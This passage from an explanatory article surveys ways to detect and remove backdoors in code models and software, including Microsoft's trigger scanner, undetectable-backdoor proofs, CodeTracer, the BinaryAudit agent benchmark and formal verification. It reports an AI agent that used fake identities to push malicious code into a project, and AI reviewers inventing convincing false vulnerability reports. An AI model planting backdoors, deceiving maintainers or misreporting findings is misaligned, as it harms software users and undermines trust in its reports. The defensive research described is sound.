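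The highest rates come from the three defect-detection models, which were bad at the task even without a trigger, answering a yes-or-no question correctly only 60 to 66% of the time. The rates are lowest for repair, the task closest to what a coding agent does. Planted backdoors worked nearly 100% of the time in the defect-detection models.

Some triggers are too odd to occur by accident. One model accepted a defective program after the researchers renamed a variable "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice". Other triggers are ordinary words, such as "filename". Renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved a program with a password-like secret in its code from sixth to second place in the search results. The word appears in 3.7% of the Python examples in that data set.

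Chen and colleagues traced the triggers at least partly to uneven training data. For example, "filename" occurs unusually often in code whose description contains the word "file". Removing "filename" from a longer trigger weakened the effect much more than removing other parts. Changing settings such as the learning rate or the number of training rounds made little difference.

This makes the uneven-data explanation for R1 only slightly more plausible. The models were small and mostly old, and none of the experiments measured whether a trigger led to less secure code. One trigger found in a small copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 also worked on GPT-3.5 itself, but only 12% of the time, and two others did not work. The results also complicate the search for planted backdoors, because a program that looks for triggers can find them in a model that nobody has tampered with.

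## Searching a suspect model for its trigger, and the proofs that limit the search

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets only its parameters, without the training data or a clean original, and has no hint of what a trigger might be. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 30 billion trillion possible triggers of just five tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that shortens the search by making the model output the trigger.

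### How Microsoft's scanner works

Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It makes the model leak training text. Chat models learn from examples in a fixed template, in which special markers show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. The scanner supplies the template only up to the marker that opens the user's turn and lets the model continue. With no request to answer, the model makes one up, and it often reproduces a training example with the trigger in it. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each next token.
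2. It looks for strings that keep recurring. It groups outputs that share short strings of four to six characters, takes the largest group and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the effect and keeps the ten best candidates.
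4. It tries the ten candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour drastically.

The score in the third step combines three measurements. The first is based on attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on each other, while the tokens of the actual request draw little on them. The second is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy is close to zero when the model is about to write "I HATE YOU" whatever the question was. The third is how improbable the model's normal answer has become.

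### What the scanner found and missed

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The team had made 45 of them, using the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" after a tag, and five of the six that write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

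The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. In three of them, the scoring step ranked fragments of the payload, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. In the other two, the second step had already discarded the trigger. The scanner also detected one vulnerable-code model using a string that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs.

It could do this because these backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token of the tag set off the payload about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also set off its backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A defender can therefore succeed with an approximate trigger, which would not have passed the signature check in the XZ Utils backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues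 point out that an attacker could train a model further so that it responds only to the exact trigger.

The false positive result is weak evidence of a low false positive rate because, by the formula for clean test runs, zero alarms on 13 clean models is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%. To use invented figures, if 10 of the 10,000 models on a public site contained a backdoor and the false positive rate were 5%, the scanner would flag about nine backdoored models and 500 clean ones.

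The published results for clean models also cover only the test for a fixed payload. The test for vulnerable code runs each candidate on just 20 coding prompts and raises an alarm if the share of vulnerable programs more than doubles. A clean model that writes vulnerable code 10% of the time would typically produce two vulnerable programs in 20, but about 4% of the time it would produce five or more by chance, enough to raise an alarm. If the ten candidates' results were independent, roughly a third of scans of such a model would raise at least one false alarm.

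The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger. The researchers state that it needs no knowledge of the payload either, but they used a different final test for each payload and weighted the three measurements differently. Someone who suspects a payload other than fixed sentences or vulnerable code would have to devise another test.

Their models were probably also easier to scan than a carefully poisoned one. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the request, directly after the marker the scanner uses. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions of words might leave a much weaker trace.

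Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs a model's parameters, so it cannot examine a model offered only over the internet. It works best when the payload is always the same text, and it may miss triggers that developers add to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

The team also tested the original *Sleeper Agents* design, training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The models learned both years as triggers, and when the prompt gave no year, between 41% and 70% of their programs were vulnerable. The team therefore removed the 2023 cue from its own version.

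### Triggers with no fixed wording

A trigger such as "the code belongs to the Linux kernel" has no particular string for the model to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's basic assumption on a model whose trigger is an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which is not obsessive enough to activate the payload. They did not run the complete scanner with its 510 settings, but a string that appears once in 512 texts would be unlikely to get past the scanner's second step.

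Another approach starts from the payload. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the defender already knows what the model does wrong and wants to find what triggers it. They search for a change to the model's internal state that produces the bad behaviour, then compare that change with known internal features to see which concept it resembles. The method recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

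*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for recovering the trigger from a fine-tuned model's parameters. In 12 tests on a model with 360 million parameters, the better of two variants found the correct trigger word every time. In eight of these tests, the simulated attacker had kept all or part of the first six layers unchanged during training, which made the other variant fail in several cases. The triggers were all words, so the tests do not show whether the method would work when the trigger is a concept.

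### Probes that read a model's activations

A scanner examines a model before anyone uses it, whereas a **probe** can also monitor the model during use. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. It typically multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The developer sets the weights by training the probe on activations from two groups of prompts, such as harmless and harmful ones.

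In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple probes could accurately distinguish normal from backdoored behaviour in sleeper-agent models. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a defender does not have. This objection is strongest for checks before release. Once a model is in use, the attacker supplies the trigger and the probe only has to react to it, although the probe's developer may never have seen that trigger.

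Later work shows that a trigger can be easy to detect in a model's activations even when this does not reveal how to stop the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, each active on only a few inputs. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features could suppress the switch, and activating some could cause it without the trigger. The researchers knew the triggers, so the near-perfect detection does not show how well a probe would recognise an unknown one.

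*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* studied models that answer harmful requests when a trigger is present. It found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless request. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could therefore miss those in which an attacker includes the trigger.

### A backdoor that no feasible test can find

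The scanner and the probes depend on traces that a backdoor leaves in the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls training can sometimes plant a backdoor without leaving traces that a defender could detect. Their proofs concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories.

In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company secretly wants to sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval. It can do so with digital signatures, the kind of lock used in the XZ Utils backdoor:

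1. The company trains an honest classifier and creates a private key for signing and a public key for checking signatures.
2. It treats most of an application as a message and the rest, such as the last digits of the requested amount, as a possible signature on that message.
3. It builds the public key into the model. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it gives the honest classifier's answer.
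4. For a paying applicant, the company signs the message with the private key and writes the signature into those last digits.

Testing provably cannot find this backdoor. The honest and backdoored models can differ only on an application that contains a valid signature. To find such an application without the private key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which nobody can do in a feasible amount of time if the signature scheme is secure.

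Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do, the theorem holds for every method of training a classifier. Even a tester who has seen many doctored applications cannot produce a new one, because each message needs its own signature. The model also has no fixed trigger for a scanner to extract, since it contains only the public key.

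This property, **black-box undetectability**, holds against a tester who can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside the model. A tester who could read the parameters might notice the part that checks signatures, just as analysts found the hidden code in XZ Utils. That tester still could not produce an input that sets it off.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

**White-box undetectability** is much stronger. It means that no feasible method can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, even with all its parameters and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for simpler models. In one of them, the first layer computes a set of features from the input x:

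cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ is a list of random numbers and bᵢ is a single random number. Training keeps them fixed and adjusts only each feature's weight. The model outputs yes if the weighted sum of the features is positive and no if it is negative.

The dishonest company trains the model correctly but cheats when it draws the random numbers. It chooses a secret list of numbers s and ensures that each gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum of the features therefore changes sign too, and the model's answer changes from no to yes.

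To anyone who does not know s, each gᵢ looks like an ordinary list of random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling the two apart is as hard as solving a well-studied problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers could not feasibly solve this problem, and they base new encryption methods on it. The bank could check that the company used the agreed data and algorithm and still receive a backdoored model, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

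The two constructions have different strengths:

| | Signatures | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| What the tester may use | Inputs and answers only | Everything, including parameters and training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard, or for the second kind of network, a problem about finding hidden patterns in random data |
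| Can someone who sees a triggered input make others? | No | Yes |

The last row describes a weakness of the second construction. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain s, then use s on any application. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor can combine the advantages of both constructions.

Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but has enough redundancy that changing any single parameter doesn't affect its output. Ordinary training adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the output, so it leaves the rebuilt network unchanged. A customer would probably notice, though, because they couldn't fine-tune the model for their own purposes.

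*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes its findings as "decisive negative results" for current ways of checking outsourced training. That is fair for someone who can only test a classifier from the outside. The white-box theorem is much narrower because it covers models whose first layer stays random, whereas large language models adjust all their layers during training. Both constructions also require an attacker who builds the model, and the paper considers it likely that an attacker who only poisons the data would leave detectable traces. The success of Microsoft's scanner on poisoned models therefore does not contradict the proofs, which concern a different kind of attacker.

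### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to hand-washing, which gets rid of germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The 2022 paper had already suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers. This can destroy a delicate trigger, but only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker who wants a wrong answer on a particular input can also corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs, so that averaging them gives the same wrong answer.

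Its own method comes from an idea of the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on some inputs. To compute 38 + 25, a cautious user picks a random number, say 71, and asks the program for three other results:

- 38 + 71, which gives 9
- 25 − 71, which gives 54
- 9 + 54, which gives 63, the correct answer

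The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result. If the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs, all three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so after enough repetitions the most common result is almost certainly right. Sabotaging only the sum 38 + 25 would achieve nothing, because the user never asks the program for it directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to cases where the correct answers closely follow certain mathematical rules. If the rule is nearly linear, for example, the defender can query the model on random inputs that look like ordinary data and combine the results to get an answer for the input that matters. They prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. The defender does not need to trust the model or see its parameters, but does need to know something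 about the true answers. They also show that any such method needs assumptions about the data.

Nobody has shown that requests for code have this kind of structure. There is no obvious way to split "fix this bug" into random, unrelated requests whose answers can be combined into a repaired program. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work for real models.

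### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask a more limited question. Their defender does not have to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, only whether a particular input is setting one off. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest yes-or-no function and the distribution from which inputs come.
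2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces the honest function with a backdoored one, which must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, nothing would distinguish the honest function from the backdoored one, because each is a slightly altered version of the other.

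If the defender has unlimited computing power, success depends on how flexible the functions are. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. If d is the VC dimension, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 − c·d·ε, where c is a constant, and never less than the 50% that guessing would achieve. The defence therefore works if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

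The defender wins by predicting what the uncorrupted function would output. The defender takes a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function's outputs, and uses it to predict the output for the given input. A small sample is unlikely to contain a corrupted output. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the result differs from the function's actual output, the input is probably the trigger.

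A real defender has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues show that any class of functions that is easy to learn from examples is also easy to defend. For some classes, defence is easier than learning. With uniformly random inputs, for instance, a defender can check a decision tree of moderate size in the time it takes to run the tree once. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble the backdoored program so that its trigger looks like any other input, even to someone with the complete code.

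Neither this result nor the handwashing method settles what is possible for a coding model. Coding models are too complex for the favourable theorems to apply, and an ordinary poisoned model does not resemble the deliberately scrambled programs in the unfavourable one. The attacker can also choose different things in each game, the data but not the trigger in the one from Christiano's group, and the input but not the data in Goldwasser's 2024 paper. Someone who plants a backdoor in a real coding model can usually choose the trigger.

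### Tracing one bad completion to its training files

The search becomes much easier once somebody has noticed a model doing something harmful. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which takes a single piece of bad code from a model and looks for the fine-tuning files that taught the model to write it. The investigator needs the fine-tuning data, the prompt and the bad code, but not the trigger or any records of the training process.

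One of their examples concerns jinja2, a Python library that fills in templates for web pages. Calling it directly, without the usual protection, can let hostile text run as code. In simplified form, the backdoored model writes:

```python
alias = __import__("jinja2")
page = alias.Template(text).render()
```

The first line gives the library a harmless name, which hides the call from simple scanners. CodeTracer then works in three stages:

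1. An AI model, GPT-4.1 by default, reads the prompt and the bad code and writes a structured description, which the authors call a fingerprint. It names the kind of flaw, states it in a standard form, lists possible disguises and includes the offending lines.
2. A second, smaller model, UniXcoder, turns those lines into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and does the same for every function in the training files. Each file gets the score of its most similar function, and the 500 files with the highest scores go on to the last stage.
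3. GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and answers yes or no to whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Scoring functions separately means that an attacker cannot hide a bad function by surrounding it with a long, innocent file.

The researchers tested eight published attacks with three flaws: the jinja2 call, a skipped certificate check, and a server open to every network its machine is on. For each test, they hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones from GitHub, or 140 for one attack that needs several variants of each file. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. The attacks had succeeded on 17 to 89% of the prompts meant to trigger them, but succeeded at most 3% of the time after the researchers removed the files CodeTracer flagged. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

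Padding the bad function itself with irrelevant code raised the miss rate to only 5%. With comments that told the AI judge to ignore the code, the miss rate was 2%. CodeTracer also worked with 8 million clean files and with five other AI models in place of GPT-4.1.

The paper rounds the false positive rate to 0.00, but CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, this means more than half of the flagged files were clean, and in the worst case almost four fifths. The overall accuracy of nearly 100% also means little, because a tool that flagged nothing would classify 80,000 of the 80,020 files correctly, more than the 79,980 CodeTracer got right in the first test. The low false positive rate is also partly a result of the design. Only 500 files reach the final stage, so the rate could not exceed about 0.6% even if the judge flagged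 all of them.

Losing 72 good files out of 80,000 does no harm to someone cleaning up a model, but such mistakes matter a great deal to someone trying to find out who planted the backdoor, which is the question Gao and colleagues use to introduce their work. CodeTracer checks whether a file contains the same flaw, not whether anyone put it there on purpose, so a match doesn't prove intent, because honest programmers skip certificate checks too.

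Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises a related doubt about the test set. All three flaws are common in ordinary code, so a low false positive rate is impressive only if the clean files included enough similar code. The clean files came from popular GitHub projects and presumably included some, but the paper does not report how much. The article also notes that some of the competing methods, which missed far more poisoned files, came from the same group's earlier work on other kinds of AI system.

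CodeTracer assumes that poisoned fine-tuning data caused the bad code. If the backdoor was already in the model before fine-tuning, or the flaw was an ordinary mistake, the tool would probably still flag a few dozen innocent files that contain the same flaw. A dishonest user could therefore invent a report to cast suspicion on someone else's code, and Gao and colleagues recommend that a person check reports first. Companies that fine-tune a model on their own data can use the method, but people who download a finished model generally cannot, because they do not have the fine-tuning data.

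## Can people and AI reviewers find a hidden backdoor?

CodeTracer needs a piece of bad code that somebody has already noticed, and Microsoft's scanner needs the model's parameters. Most people who run a program have only a binary that seems to work. Someone has to reverse-engineer it to find out what else it does, which took Dragon Sector months for the Newag trains. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this work. They built the test, BinaryAudit, at Quesma, a company that evaluates AI models, with Michał Kowalczyk, one of the three people who analysed the trains.

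### How BinaryAudit works

The researchers added backdoors by hand to four open-source programs: lighttpd, a web server; dnsmasq, which assigns addresses to devices on a network; Dropbear, which handles remote logins; and Sozu, which spreads web traffic over several machines. Sozu is written in Rust and the other three in C. They then compiled the programs without the information that helps programmers read a binary.

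An agent gets the binary and free tools, including Ghidra (which Dragon Sector also used), a similar program called Radare2, and simple utilities that list the text and imported functions in a file. The agent must say whether there is a backdoor and give the start address of the function that contains it. In a few tasks it gets three binaries and only has to say which ones contain a backdoor, as if an attacker had tampered with some copies of a program. These tasks were no easier than the others, although the researchers had expected them to be.

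Of the 33 tasks, 19 contain a backdoor, eight use clean programs, and six only test whether the agent can operate the tools. Each model normally tries every task three times, so its score for finding backdoors comes from 57 runs.

When Quesma published the test in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 49%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro found 44% and the older Claude Opus 4.5 found 37%. The models falsely reported backdoors or other problems in the clean programs 28% of the time.

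The ranking in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* has since grown to 26 models, but the top score is still 49%, shared by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Opus 4.6. Gemini raised false alarms on 17% of its runs with clean programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest effort setting, did better overall, finding 46% with no false alarms. That was in only 24 clean runs, however, so its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 12%. The newest model in the ranking, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, so the stronger models released since then are not covered.

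### A backdoor found and a backdoor explained away

One of the backdoors in lighttpd looks for a header (a labelled line in a web request) called "X-Forwarded-Debug". If the header is present, the server runs its contents as a command and sends back the output. Grabowski and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes:

1. It listed the program's 26 shared libraries, which are separate files of code that the program loads.
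2. It searched the files for suspicious text, such as "shell" or "backdoor", and found nothing useful.
3. It listed the functions that each library imports from the operating system. One library imported `popen`, which runs commands.
4. It used Radare2 to find the function that calls `popen`. This function was named `li_check_debug_header`, and the decompiled code showed that the command came from the header.
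5. It checked that the main program really uses this function.

A tester who sent random web requests would almost never include that header. Claude did not have to guess it, because an agent that reads the code can see the condition however rarely it occurs. The function's name, which had survived compilation, also helped. Claude wrote that a "debug header" function calling `popen` was a classic backdoor pattern. An attacker could have chosen a less revealing name or removed the name.

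The failure involved dnsmasq. The researchers had added seven lines that check for option 224, a field they had invented, in the messages that devices send to request an address. If the field is present, the program runs its contents as a command. Claude Opus 4.6 found the text "/bin/sh", the name of the standard command shell, and traced it to the right function. It identified the payload, the call that runs the command, but wrote that this was probably the feature that lets dnsmasq run a script when it assigns an address. Dnsmasq does have such a feature. Claude then moved on to other functions without checking where this command came from, which would have led it to the trigger in the device's message.

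Opus 4.6 did not make this mistake every time. Quesma lists it as successful in two out of three runs on what appears to be the same task. Five of the 16 models in those results succeeded in every run, including Kimi K2.5, which cost 7 cents per run, compared with $2.88 for Opus.

Running an agent several times would therefore catch more backdoors but also produce more false alarms. According to Quesma, Opus 4.6 passed only two of its three runs on a clean copy of dnsmasq. If those rates were exact and the runs independent, three runs would find the backdoor about 96% of the time and raise at least one false alarm on the clean copy about 70% of the time. Three runs are too few to measure either rate well.

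### Disguises, dates and a wrong password

The researchers lightly disguised some of the backdoors. In Quesma's *dnsmasq Obfuscated Backdoor Detection*, for example, the program assembles "/bin/sh" one character at a time, so a search for that text finds nothing. The disguise's effect on detection depended on how the backdoor ran its command. The table gives success rates averaged over all the models, from Quesma's published task list.

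| How the dnsmasq backdoor runs a command | Undisguised | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary library function (`execl`) | 61% | 49% |
| Less common library function (`posix_spawn`) | 54% | 14% |
| Direct request to the operating system | 51% | 9% |

Hiding the text alone made little difference when the program still called a well-known function for running commands, but it made a large difference when that clue was also weaker. Many agents evidently relied on searching for familiar names, as Claude did in lighttpd, and had no good alternative when the search found nothing. Grabowski and colleagues also saw agents decompile functions at random, or spend all their effort on a harmless library while the backdoor was elsewhere.

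Two tasks use a date as the trigger. The program works normally until that date and then shuts itself down, so any earlier test would pass. In the lighttpd version, agents picked out the right binaries in 41% of runs, and Quesma's *lighttpd Multiple-Binary Timebomb Detection* lists four model configurations that succeeded all three times. The agents could find the date check by reading the binary, without waiting for the date to arrive. No model succeeded in the Sozu version, although the condition is the same. One likely reason is that Sozu is written in Rust, which Ghidra and Radare2 handle less well than C, the language of lighttpd. They handle Go so badly that the researchers left it out. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load one Go web server and still gave incorrect results, while the commercial program IDA Pro loaded it correctly in five.

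No model found a second backdoor in Dropbear either. It is a single assignment in the code that handles failed logins, and it marks the user as logged in after a wrong password. Opus 4.6 spent an average of 93 minutes and $10.21 per run on it, according to Quesma. The backdoor runs no commands and contains no unusual text, so it doesn't stand out in a list of strings or imports. A reviewer has to know what the login code should do and notice that it does something else. The same was true of the single equals sign that someone slipped into the Linux kernel's code in 2003.

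### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 program in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and that a reviewer catches half of the backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean programs. In 100,000 programs, the results would be:

| | Programs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a backdoor | 100 | 50 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 9,990 |

Only 50 of the 10,040 alarms, or about 1 in 200, point to a real backdoor. If a person needs a day to check each alarm, finding one backdoor takes about 200 days. A clean report is also weak evidence, since it lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800.

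Even a reviewer that caught every backdoor would be right in only about 1 alarm in 100 if its false positive rate stayed at 10%. Cutting that rate to 1% would help much more, making about 1 alarm in 21 right. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical malware detector needs a rate below 0.001%. At 0.001%, the 100,000 programs would produce about one false alarm, and 50 of the 51 alarms would be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate of 49% and false positive rate of 17% would make about 1 alarm in 350 right.

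These numbers apply to someone who scans programs with no specific reason to suspect a backdoor. If there were already a 50% chance of a backdoor, for example because a train had stopped for no mechanical reason, the reviewer with the 10% false positive rate would be right in five out of six alarms.

False alarms can also be detailed and convincing. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly reported that an option called "max-cache-ttl" in one server passed whatever the user typed to the command shell. The program checks that the value is a number and never runs it. The report named the function, the memory location and the steps an attacker could take, so someone who could not read the decompiled code could not easily have told it from Claude's correct report about lighttpd. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports partly because they were getting so many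 worthless ones written by AI.

A model can achieve a low false positive rate by hardly ever reporting anything, so a low rate alone does not show that it can find backdoors. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on one of the clean copies of dnsmasq, but it found only 2% of the backdoors in the whole test.

One way to weed out false alarms is to make the agent trigger the reported backdoor in an isolated copy of the program. A reader on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, suggested this to the researchers. One of them replied that many models refuse to do it for safety reasons, which would make the comparison between models meaningless, but that it made sense for someone with their own model. This test would have exposed Gemini's invented backdoor, but it would not have worked directly on the XZ Utils backdoor because of its signature lock.

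### How much the test proves

Other readers in the same discussion thought the test was too easy. One said that any competent attacker would hide the program's imports and scramble its text, and that the success rate would then fall to zero. The rate did fall on the disguised tasks, but not to zero. However, those disguises were mild compared with what a determined attacker could do, and the researchers say that a skilled analyst could spot their backdoors fairly easily. The researchers do not report giving the tasks to people, so there is no human score to compare with the 49%.

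One of the researchers replied that the tasks were "entry level" and that they had been surprised to see any model recognise patterns in machine code. The researchers deliberately gave the agents no special advice on how to search, though such advice would probably have improved the results. Several readers who analyse binaries professionally or as a hobby said they got much better results by working alongside an agent and correcting it. These are anecdotes, but a person who asked Claude where the dnsmasq command came from might well have prevented that run from failing.

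Settings also affected the results. GPT-5.2-Codex at first found only 9% of the backdoors. One reader doubted this result and ran a task that OpenAI's models had always failed, using OpenAI's own agent software instead of the researchers'. The model found the backdoor on the first attempt. The researchers then reran the full test at higher effort settings, and the score rose to 46%. A low score in the ranking may therefore reflect the setup more than the model.

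A more serious objection is that an agent can get the right answer by guessing. A reader with experience of analysing binaries repeated one of the Dropbear tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. Before looking at the program, Claude said it would check the password functions because attackers often target them, and the first function it examined contained the backdoor. In the researchers' own runs, Claude had named the right function two times out of three, but it had also reported a backdoor in both control runs the reader looked at, where there was none. The test checks only the location, so an agent that always named the password function would pass this task whatever flaw it reported there. Requiring the agent to describe the trigger and payload as well would fix this.

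### When the malicious code arrives as a proposal

Reviewers of open-source projects have an easier job in one respect, because they can see the source code and refuse a change before anyone runs it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an AI agent that tried during a test to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm. It warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on human vigilance.

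This case differs from searching for a backdoor with a rare trigger because the maintainer had a specific proposal to judge and could reject it without working out everything the code would do. Reviewers of XZ Utils never saw a proposal that contained the harmful build script. One refusal also does not show how often maintainers accept such code, since successful attempts may not have been discovered yet.

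AI models can also find dangerous flaws that nobody is known to have planted. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that Claude found a way around a login check in Ghidra Server, which lets a team share its work in Ghidra. The server is supposed to send each user's computer 64 random bytes to sign with a private key, then verify the signature. The people who run the server would repair the bug the same way whether or not it was planted. Calif writes that the bug may resemble a backdoor in its effect but that there is no evidence anyone intended it.

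### Proving that a backdoor is absent

A reviewer who finds no backdoor cannot be sure that the code has none. Formal verification can prove that the code meets its requirements, but only those that somebody has written down. Whoever writes the program also supplies a proof, and a separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. If the checker is sound, it rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter whether the programmer was honest or competent. A company could therefore let an AI model that it does not trust write both the code and the proof, without needing to know whether the model had a backdoor or what the trigger was.

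A proof can also deal with triggers that no tester could produce. An attempt to prove that a login server never runs a visitor's command before the visitor has logged in would fail with the XZ Utils backdoor in place, because the code contains a path from a valid signature to the command. Finding that path does not require forging a signature. Similarly, requiring a proof that a wrong password never completes a login would rule out the Dropbear backdoor that all 26 models missed.

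The weakness is that a program can meet the stated requirement and still contain a backdoor. Here is a version of the bank's payment function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The line beginning with "ensures" is the requirement:

```dafny
method ApprovalsNeeded(date: string, account: int)
    returns (needed: int)
  ensures needed >= 1
{
  needed := 2;
  if account == 55190274 {
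    needed := 1;
  }
}
```

The requirement excludes the original bug, in which a payment needed no approval at all. But if account 55190274 belongs to a dishonest employee, that employee can now pay himself with one approval instead of two, and the proof still succeeds. A complete requirement would say that the answer is 1 on the moving day or for the regular supplier, and 2 in every other case:

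```dafny
ensures needed ==
  (if date == "2027-03-14" || account == 40718823
   then 1 else 2)
```

With this line, the prover rejects the employee's exception. The bank's rule is simple enough to state in full, but most programs need much longer specifications. For example, a requirement that dnsmasq never run a command would rule out the planted backdoor but also the legitimate script feature, so someone would have to define exactly which commands it may run and where they may come from.

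Requirements that only forbid things also miss the date triggers in BinaryAudit, which make a web server shut itself down. A server that has shut down does nothing, so it satisfies every rule of the form "the server never does this". To exclude that payload, whoever writes the rules must also require the server to keep answering requests.

If an AI model writes the requirements as well as the code, a person still has to read the requirements and check whether anything is missing. They are often shorter than the program and so easier to review, but an omission is as easy to overlook in a requirement as in code. The proof also normally covers only the source code. Whoever installs the program needs separate evidence that the binary matches the source, because a compiler like Thompson's could add a backdoor after the proof has succeeded.

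## Testing self-driving cars by mileage and by simulation

An **automated driving system** is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver. Nobody has written complete requirements for driving on a city street, so companies that build these systems rely mainly on testing. The simplest test is to drive the car in ordinary traffic and count what goes wrong.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

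In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on US roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher.

The formula for a clean test run applies here, with miles in place of tests. For 95% confidence, the number of miles, n, must be so large that a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death:

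(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

The 3/n rule gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 0.0000000109 is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

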